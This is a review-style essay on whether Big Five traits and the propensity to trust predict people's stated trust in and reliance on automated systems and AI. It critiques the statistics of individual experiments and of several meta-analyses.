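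Both results are shaky. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux say this analysis covers the 156 recruiters who saw the wrong algorithmic recommendation, but their table lists 287 observations, the number who saw any algorithmic recommendation, and the fit statistics match the larger figure. If the model did include all 287, about half of them had no wrong advice to follow. The researchers also measured propensity to trust algorithms in general, but they left it out of this model and did not test whether it predicted actual reliance on one.

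### Do trait effects fade?

If traits matter most when people know little about a system, their effects should shrink as people use it. Data from a 2025 experiment, mainly with Chinese students, can be used to check this. Participants steered a simulated aircraft past radar and could send four AI-controlled drones to inspect targets. Eighty people used a desktop computer and 87 used virtual reality. All answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and rated their trust in the drones twice, after a short training session and after the mission.

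| Trait's correlation with trust | Desktop, before | Desktop, after | Virtual reality, before | Virtual reality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .315 | .186 | .323 | .025 |
| Emotional stability | −.071 | .286 | −.022 | .054 |

Extraverts started out more trusting in both groups. In the virtual reality group, that difference had disappeared after one mission, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about .01 in a test based on the published correlations). The smaller drop in the desktop group could easily be chance. Emotional stability correlated with trust in the desktop group, but only after the mission. Perhaps calm people are less rattled by alarms and so blame the drones less, though with five traits, two groups and two occasions, one such correlation might also arise by chance.

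Initial trust predicted later trust in both groups (r = .35 and .41). A trait could therefore affect later trust through initial trust, but the effect would be small. For extraversion in virtual reality, it would be about .13 (.323 × .414).

The researchers also concluded that virtual reality raised initial trust and lowered later trust. This seems to be an error, because they applied a different mathematical transformation to each group's scores before comparing the averages. Reversing the transformations gives initial trust of about 4.7 out of 7 on the desktop and 4.3 in virtual reality, and later trust of about 5.1 on the desktop and 5.0 in virtual reality. The researchers also did not analyse how often each person used the drones, so the results concern only stated trust.

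Trust can also change considerably within a single session. In two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University, it rose during uneventful automated driving, fell after a malfunction and recovered once the system worked again.

Personal traits might explain whose trust changes most. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports an experiment in which 130 people did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. The researchers sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", "disbelievers" and "oscillators" according to how their trust changed. The three types differed significantly on seven of the 28 personal characteristics surveyed beforehand, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such differences. But the researchers derived the types from the same 130 people, and a new sample might divide differently.

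### Drivers and ships' officers

*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* summarises a simulator study in which Li and colleagues recorded drivers' behaviour as well as their self-reports. Drivers who scored higher on openness reported less trust in the automation, monitored it more often, and took over control more often, earlier and for longer. This is the clearest case in these studies of a Big Five trait predicting reliance. More extraverted drivers also reported less trust, but they behaved no differently.

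Distrust is only one reason to take over from an automated car. The review suggests that people high in openness seek intellectually demanding tasks and so rely less on automation. They may also be curious about what the car is doing. Either motive would lead them to monitor the car more and take over more often, even if they thought the automation was entirely safe.

Other studies do not support a link between openness and trust. Openness was unrelated to trust in the hierarchical model of automated driving, and another study that the review cites conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. In the reviewers' own sample of 467 people, openness correlated −.02 with general trust in AI. These findings concern stated trust, so they do not directly contradict the behavioural result. That result needs to be replicated with another group of drivers whose behaviour is recorded.

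It is less clear that the influence of personality fades among people who use automation in daily life. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, surveyed users of partially automated cars, which control speed and steering but need a driver who watches the road. Four in five used the automation at least once or twice a week, yet more neurotic drivers still trusted it less and felt less safe. Extraversion made no difference, and the ten-item questionnaire measured the other three traits too poorly to analyse.

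So neuroticism can still matter after drivers have had a lot of practice with the automation. This may be because nervous drivers switch it off sooner and never get the uneventful experience that would reassure them. The most distrustful people had probably stopped using the automation or had never bought such a car, and their absence from this survey would make the effect look smaller than it is among drivers in general.

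Drivers who trusted the automation more reported being more willing to do other things while it was on. Drivers said they switched it off mainly when they did not trust it or when they wanted to drive for fun.

There is little evidence so far on the role of traits in professional use of newer systems. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed maritime students and people with seagoing experience about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They completed a technology-anxiety scale, then looked at radar and chart images of two encounters at sea, with and without the assistant's advice.

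Most participants reported little anxiety about technology. Their trust was moderate and hardly differed between a simple encounter and a crowded one. They tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, but there was little to change, because the assistant always recommended the correct action and participants had mostly chosen it already. Jirak and colleagues did not test whether the more anxious participants trusted or followed the assistant less.

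### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

Questions about trust usually concern only the machine, but people deciding whether to rely on it compare it with an alternative. Hass's students compared the software with their own visual judgement and with the satisfaction of working out the answer. Drivers compared an automated journey with the enjoyment of driving themselves. A trait can affect how a person judges either option. An anxious person may distrust the software but distrust her own judgement even more, in which case anxiety would lower stated trust and increase reliance.

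The recruiters show a different kind of gap between reported trust and reliance. Their trust ratings were considered opinions about the source, but the recommendation could affect how they read the two CVs before they formed any opinion about it. Someone may sincerely report little trust in an algorithm without noticing how much it has changed their view of a candidate.

In Hass's data, an internal locus of control correlated .19 with initial trust, and initial trust correlated .14 with use. If the trait affects use only through initial trust, its expected correlation with use is .19 × .14, or about .03. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power would take around 8,700 people. The null results for personality and behaviour are therefore to be expected under the path models and cannot refute them. They do show that a personality test is little help in predicting which student will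 hand over the diagnosis.

Trust between people may follow a similar pattern. Sharan and Romano cite an earlier study in which the Big Five predicted beliefs about another person and the intention to trust them, but not trusting behaviour. The propensity to trust predicted all three. This narrower trait also seems likely to predict reliance on machines better than the Big Five do, but Hass's evidence is mixed. The trust items from the complacency scale and the trust rating before the main task had small but significant correlations with use, though the rating asked about the software itself, which students had already tried on five images. The reworded Jian scale did not significantly predict use.

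### When more trust means more mistakes

A trait that raises trust can lead people to accept more of an aid's mistakes as well as more of its help, though designers often welcome such a trait because trusting people will accept the product. A general readiness to trust does not help a person distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and two users cannot tell when it is wrong. The user who follows 90% of its recommendations follows 72 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, and the user who follows 60% follows 48 correct ones and 12 wrong ones.

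Whether the trusting or the sceptical user does better depends on how accurate they are without the aid, so a trusting disposition can help a novice but hurt an expert. If both would be right 70% of the time alone, the trusting user gets 79 cases right and the sceptical one 76. If both would be right 90% of the time alone, the trusting user gets 81 right and the sceptical one 84.

This risk is obvious in partially automated cars, where the driver is there to catch the system's mistakes. Nordhoff and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the system more were more willing to turn their attention to something else. If calm people trust the car more, they could be more likely to buy it but worse at supervising it. The survey did not record accidents or missed hazards, so this is only a possibility. Several of the maritime participants worried about a longer-term risk, that junior officers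 who always have an assistant would never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

To separate useful trust from over-reliance, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice and measure acceptance of each separately. A trait that improves judgement should raise acceptance of the right advice, lower acceptance of the wrong advice, or both. Conscientiousness may be such a trait, since more conscientious recruiters were less likely to accept the wrong recommendation. But it might equally make people more sceptical of every recommendation, and Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did not report the comparison needed to tell which.

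### Small stakes and short encounters

Most of these participants had very little to lose. Nothing depended on Sharan and Romano's card game. Hass told students they could earn up to $8 for good performance, but no patient would suffer from a missed cancer. The recruiters knew their task from their jobs, but nobody would be hired based on their answers. Low stakes could hide the effect of neuroticism in particular, because anxious participants have no reason to worry. They could also exaggerate the effect of curiosity, because participants can try an unfamiliar system without risk.

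Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, and several used student samples. A few dozen people per group are enough to detect the difference between a good machine and a bad one, but too few to detect a trait correlation of .10. Larger samples would help only if the task also gave people a real reason to rely on the system, which the card game did not.

The systems were narrow. They flagged a weapon, judged a photograph, recommended a candidate or kept a car in its lane. None was the kind of AI agent that Wheeler and colleagues asked about. Besides accepting or rejecting answers, an agent's user decides which accounts it may open, how much money it may spend and whether to check its work before anything becomes final. Researchers could give people a propensity-to-trust questionnaire before they start using an agent, then record over several months how often they approve its actions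 without looking at them and how often those actions turn out to be wrong.

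## Meta-analyses and reviews: how large the effects are

Most of the experiments were too small to detect a correlation of .10 between a trait and trust, and surveys of 300 people are often too small as well. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies to get a more precise figure. Researchers have done this for trust in AI, acceptance of robots and acceptance of AI writing tools, but their averages for the same trait can differ widely, from .03 to .31 for openness.

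### How pooling works

Meta-analysts first convert every result to a common measure, such as r, and then give larger studies more weight. How much more depends on what they assume. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate one true correlation and differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true correlation itself varies from study to study. The weight of a study with n people is then

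1 / (1/(n − 3) + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true correlations. (Analysts apply this to correlations that they have slightly transformed to make their errors comparable.) If τ² is zero, the weight is simply n − 3, and a very large study can swamp the rest.

Fixed-effect and random-effects models can weight the same surveys differently. In four surveys described earlier, openness correlated with favourable attitudes toward AI at .14 among 298 Americans, .06 among 922 Poles, .16 among 3,689 Japanese adults and .37 among 253 Chinese medical students. A fixed-effect model gives the Japanese survey 72% of the weight and produces an average of .15. A random-effects model gives it 30% and produces an average of .17, with a 95% confidence interval from about .08 to .27.

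To see whether results differ by more than chance, analysts calculate Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the fixed-effect average, multiplied by its weight. If k studies all had the same true correlation, Q would be about k − 1. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that level:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the four surveys, Q is 22.1, compared with about 3 expected by chance alone, so I² is 86%. Researchers usually call 25% low, 50% moderate and 75% high. But I² does not measure how far apart the true correlations are, and it can be high even when they differ only slightly, if the studies are large. The standard deviation of the true correlations, the square root of τ², is a better measure of that spread, and here it is about .09.

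Many meta-analysts also correct for unreliable questionnaires, which make correlations look weaker than they are. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of .20 between scales with reliabilities of .73 and .80 becomes

.20 / √(.73 × .80) = .26

The corrected figure estimates how strongly the trait and the attitude would be related if researchers could measure both perfectly. When the actual questionnaires are used to predict attitudes, the correlation is still only .20. The correction also widens the confidence interval by the same proportion, and it does not fix other problems, such as two scales that share a question.

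### Three sets of averages for the Big Five

*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) pooled 592 results from 104 articles on trust in AI. Its literature search ended in April 2023. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 26 studies in which people met a physical robot. *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance* (Li, 2026) pooled 44 studies of university students and tools such as ChatGPT.

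The table gives average correlations before correction for unreliability. A minus sign means that people higher on the trait were less trusting or accepting.

| | Yu: trust in AI | Esterwood and colleagues: robots | Li: AI writing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .03 | .24 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | −.04 | −.02 | .24 |
| Extraversion | .09 | .25 | .18 |
| Agreeableness | .08 | .20 | .14 |
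| Neuroticism | −.09 | −.03 | −.22 |
| Studies per trait | 5–13 | 5–18 | 33–42 |
| People per trait | 1,833–2,273 | 123–991 | 10,789–13,847 |

#### Trust in AI

Yu's averages are all small, between −.09 and .09. After correction, only agreeableness (.10) and neuroticism (−.11) have confidence intervals that exclude zero. Results for these two traits varied less across studies than expected by chance, but with only five or six studies of each, this is weak evidence that the effects are the same everywhere.

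Yu's average for openness is close to zero because the five studies had conflicting results (I² = 93%). The corrected interval runs from −.26 to .35, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

Counting significant results, an older way of reviewing research, would give a very different impression. Among 58 papers on personality and trust in AI systems published between 2008 and 2021, eight found that more open people trusted the systems more. Nine found the same for agreeable people and five for extraverts, though one found the opposite for extraverts. Three found less trust among neurotic people, and the results for conscientiousness split three to two. But only 18 papers measured all five traits, and many of the relationships they tested were not significant. Counting also ignores the size of each study and of its effect, so the average effect of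 openness could still be near zero despite eight positive findings.

#### Robots

Esterwood and colleagues found that extraverted, open and agreeable people were more accepting of robots, but the studies were very small. The five that measured conscientiousness had 123 participants in total, and the confidence interval for that trait (−.54 to .50) is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

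The 18 studies of extraversion averaged about 46 people each. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, so if significant results are more likely to be published, the published correlations will be too high on average. Researchers look for this bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on either side of the average, and a gap on one side suggests that some results were never published. Esterwood and colleagues' plot was skewed toward positive correlations, which they interpret as moderate publication bias.

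Their estimates are also hard to interpret. The average correlation for extraversion is .25, but its interval runs from .19 to .53, with a midpoint of .36. The averages are probably uncorrected and the intervals corrected, in which case the corrected correlation would be about .36.

They also report that "personality" as a whole correlates .16 with acceptance. This figure has no clear meaning because it averages different traits, with neuroticism reversed, and these traits don't form a single scale on which people can score higher or lower.

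#### AI writing tools

Li's review has far more studies and participants per trait than the other two. It is also the only one that deals mainly with generative AI, and the only one in which the average correlation is clearly different from zero for all five traits. The correlations varied between studies, with I² ranging from 63% for agreeableness to 78% for openness. Li's figures imply that the true correlation ranges from roughly .1 to .5 across settings for openness and from about 0 to .3 for agreeableness, so a university could not assume that the average applied to its own students.

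Li tested for publication bias using trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the funnel plot is symmetrical and then recalculates the average effect. The average effect fell from .31 to .28 for openness and weakened from −.22 to −.20 for neuroticism, so this kind of bias would not change the conclusions much.

Two other reasons for caution are more serious. Li did not preregister the review (publish a plan before starting), so readers cannot tell which decisions about inclusion and analysis came after the results were known. Li acknowledges this. The article also identifies the 44 studies only by codes, S01 to S44, and details such as country, sample size and questionnaire, and its reference list does not match works to codes. Using the article alone, readers cannot look up S08, the largest study, and check its correlations. Li says the accompanying files contain the search log,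 screening records and extraction database, which may make such checks possible.

Li treats regression results inconsistently. Li reports dropping 15 studies because they gave regression coefficients without simple correlations, yet 17 of the 187 results in the analysis are converted regression coefficients. Both statements could be true if some studies gave correlations for certain traits and only regression coefficients for others, but Li does not explain this. The conversion can make a large difference to individual results. Among the Chinese medical students, for example, the regression coefficient for agreeableness was twice its correlation with positive attitudes.

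One of the robustness checks is also puzzling. Li averaged results so that each study contributed at most one per trait, and the numbers of studies for the five traits do add up to 187. But Li then reports, for each trait, how much results varied within studies and how much between them, which cannot be separated with only one result per study. Unless Li used the results from before averaging, this check cannot have worked as described.

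#### Regional differences

Li found that openness correlated .39 with acceptance in North America and .21 in East Asia. For neuroticism, the correlations were −.30 and −.15. Countries' individualism scores explained about 18% of the variance between studies in the correlations for openness and 15% in those for neuroticism. Li's explanation is that students in collectivist countries pay more attention to what teachers and classmates do, so personality affects their acceptance less.

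Other evidence counts against a general rule that personality matters less in collectivist countries. In Nordhoff and Lehtonen's survey of drivers in nine countries, the link between neuroticism and trust was by far the strongest in China. Among Chinese medical students, openness correlated with positive attitudes at .37, which is higher than in the American, Polish or Japanese surveys. These results don't refute the regional pattern for writing tools, because the drivers and medical students were judging different things from Li's participants.

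### Narrower traits and stated trust

Yu also pooled results for traits closer to the subject. Propensity to trust other people correlated .21 with trust in AI across 12 studies, or .25 after correction. This correlation is stronger than the average for any Big Five trait in the review, and consistent with the weak positive link that individual surveys suggest.

Attitude toward technology, a category in which Yu includes affinity for technology and personal innovativeness, correlated .58 with trust in AI, or .65 after correction. The link is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain. Only eight studies contributed to the estimate, I² was 98%, and the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations extends to 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. Attitude toward AI itself correlated only .22 with trust across 20 studies, and it is hard to see why liking technology in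 general should predict trust in AI so much better than liking AI does. A few studies with overlapping questions could produce such a result. Yu gives no separate average for the propensity to trust automation, which is more directly relevant than either attitude.

Averaging results for stated trust and behaviour can hide differences between them. In Yu's comparison of the two, conscientious people reported slightly more trust (.04) but relied on AI less (−.12), while older people reported slightly less trust (−.06) but relied on AI more (.13). Neither contrast was significant when Yu tested it, and each is based on about 20 results or fewer. The finding for conscientiousness resembles that of the French experiment, in which conscientious recruiters were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation. However, Yu's analysis includes that experiment, so the two findings are not fully independent.

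### Traits compared with the system and the task

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) reports that trust correlated .16 on average with human-related factors and .41 with factors related to the automation, which correspond to about 3% and 17% of the variance. This older finding is often taken to show that the machine matters more than the person.

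A second comparison in the same paper points the other way. Besides 63 correlations from 16 studies, the paper pooled 164 differences between groups from 30 studies. In the group comparisons, human-related factors made a difference of .49 standard deviations and automation-related factors .53, which is nearly the same. "Human-related" is also a much broader category than personality, so neither figure measures the effect of a trait such as openness.

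A later meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all significantly predicted trust. Significance alone does not show how the three compare in strength.

In Yu's review, the actual or perceived performance of an AI system correlated .23 with trust. That is far higher than the correlation for any Big Five trait and about the same as for the propensity to trust people. The effect was much larger in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, where trust in good and bad systems differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, equivalent to correlations of about .60 to .78. But the experimenters chose how bad to make the bad systems, and the effect would probably be much smaller in a study comparing 95% with 90% accuracy. The influence of the system relative to that of the person therefore depends on how much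 the systems differ.

#### When people prefer a human

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 experimental studies, with more than 119,000 participants, that compared responses to AI with responses to a human doing the same job. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by .15 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen person judging the human would give a better rating than a randomly chosen person judging the AI about 54 times in 100.

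That small average combines effects ranging from a strong preference for humans (−2.04) to a strong preference for AI (1.53), and I² was 93%. Li and colleagues tested which features of the AI, the task and the participants explained the differences between studies. The table shows how the relative acceptance of AI changed with each feature when the others were held constant.

| Feature | Change, in standard deviations | p |
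|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | .475 | below .001 |
| AI looks or talks like a human | −.376 | .009 |
| AI acts instead of giving advice | −.335 | below .001 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | −.228 | .018 |
| Task involves a moral decision | −.204 | .021 |
| Study took place in an English-speaking country | .191 | .012 |
| Participants were mainly students | .019 | .852 |
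| Average age, per year | −.007 | .202 |
| Share of women, per percentage point | .000 | .864 |

The AI's perceived capability and role made large differences. An AI that seems more capable than people and only gives advice would score about .8 standard deviations higher than one that acts on its own and does not seem more capable. Wheeler and colleagues similarly found that people welcome an agent for some tasks and not others.

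Users' characteristics may still matter, because Li and colleagues compared whole samples, not individuals. Suppose women rated AI half a standard deviation lower than men in every study. If every sample were half women, each would have the same mix of high and low ratings, and comparing the samples would show no effect of gender. The samples did average almost exactly 50% women. Age poses a similar problem, because average age varies much less between samples than age does between the people in them.

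They also did not test personality, propensity to trust or attitudes to technology. Their results show that the system and the task matter a great deal, but they provide no estimate of a trait's effect for comparison.

#### A path model built from 40 studies

Meta-analysts can also average the correlation between each pair of variables across studies and fit a path model to the averages. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. People who thought AI was useful and expected it to perform well were more willing to use it. In the model, trust in AI and attitudes toward it mediated this link.

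This supports the idea that trust and attitudes influence the intention to use AI fairly directly, while beliefs about the system influence it less directly. Traits would then be even less direct influences, but the model as presented does not include any. Pooling also does not establish the direction of causation, since averaging one-off surveys only makes the correlations more precise.

Li proposed a similar sequence for students, in which openness and conscientiousness raise the perceived usefulness of a writing tool, which in turn raises the intention to use it. Li's review recorded which results concerned usefulness, ease of use or intention, but reports no test of the sequence. No one has yet used pooled correlations to test whether traits add anything to judgements of risk and benefit.

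### Why the averages differ

The three reviews measured different outcomes. Yu's covers trust, including some measures of behaviour. Li's combines how useful students thought a tool was, how easy they found it, whether they intended to use it and, in some studies, whether they actually used it. Averaging these outcomes can obscure a trait's effect. In *Who is most likely to accept AI chatbots*, a survey of 233 students in China, more neurotic students found chatbots harder to use, while openness and agreeableness were linked to how useful students thought chatbots were.

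Study design also affects the size of the correlations. Yu pooled many experiments in which participants saw different versions of a system. Combining good and bad versions can weaken a trait's correlation with trust, as it did for propensity in McGrath and colleagues' first study. Li mostly pooled surveys in which students rated a tool they knew, and only 13 of the 44 studies measured behaviour at all. A habit of agreeing with every statement may also have strengthened the correlations in these surveys.

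Missing results could push the averages in the other direction. Yu left out 67 articles that did not report enough information to calculate a correlation. When a trait has no effect, researchers often write only that it was "not significant", so the missing correlations may well be smaller than the ones Yu could use. Yu calculated that it would take more than 1.3 million unpublished null results to cancel the overall effect, but this is weak evidence about personality because the calculation combined all the predictors, from age to the perceived ability of the AI. Esterwood and colleagues avoided this kind of calculation because different versions of it give very different answers.

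Li has another explanation for the high figures. Writing is personal, so a tool that drafts a student's essay may appeal to curiosity or provoke anxiety in a way a spreadsheet does not. Li reports that the averages for openness and neuroticism are 30% to 40% larger than in meta-analyses of workplace technology. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is also between students and employees, and between recent tools and older ones. Having the same students rate a writing assistant and a spreadsheet would be a much better test.

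The single surveys give some evidence that students differ from other adults. Li's correlation of .31 for openness is about twice the correlation among American or Japanese adults and five times the one in the Polish survey. Only the Chinese medical students had a higher correlation, and they were about the same age as the people in Li's review.
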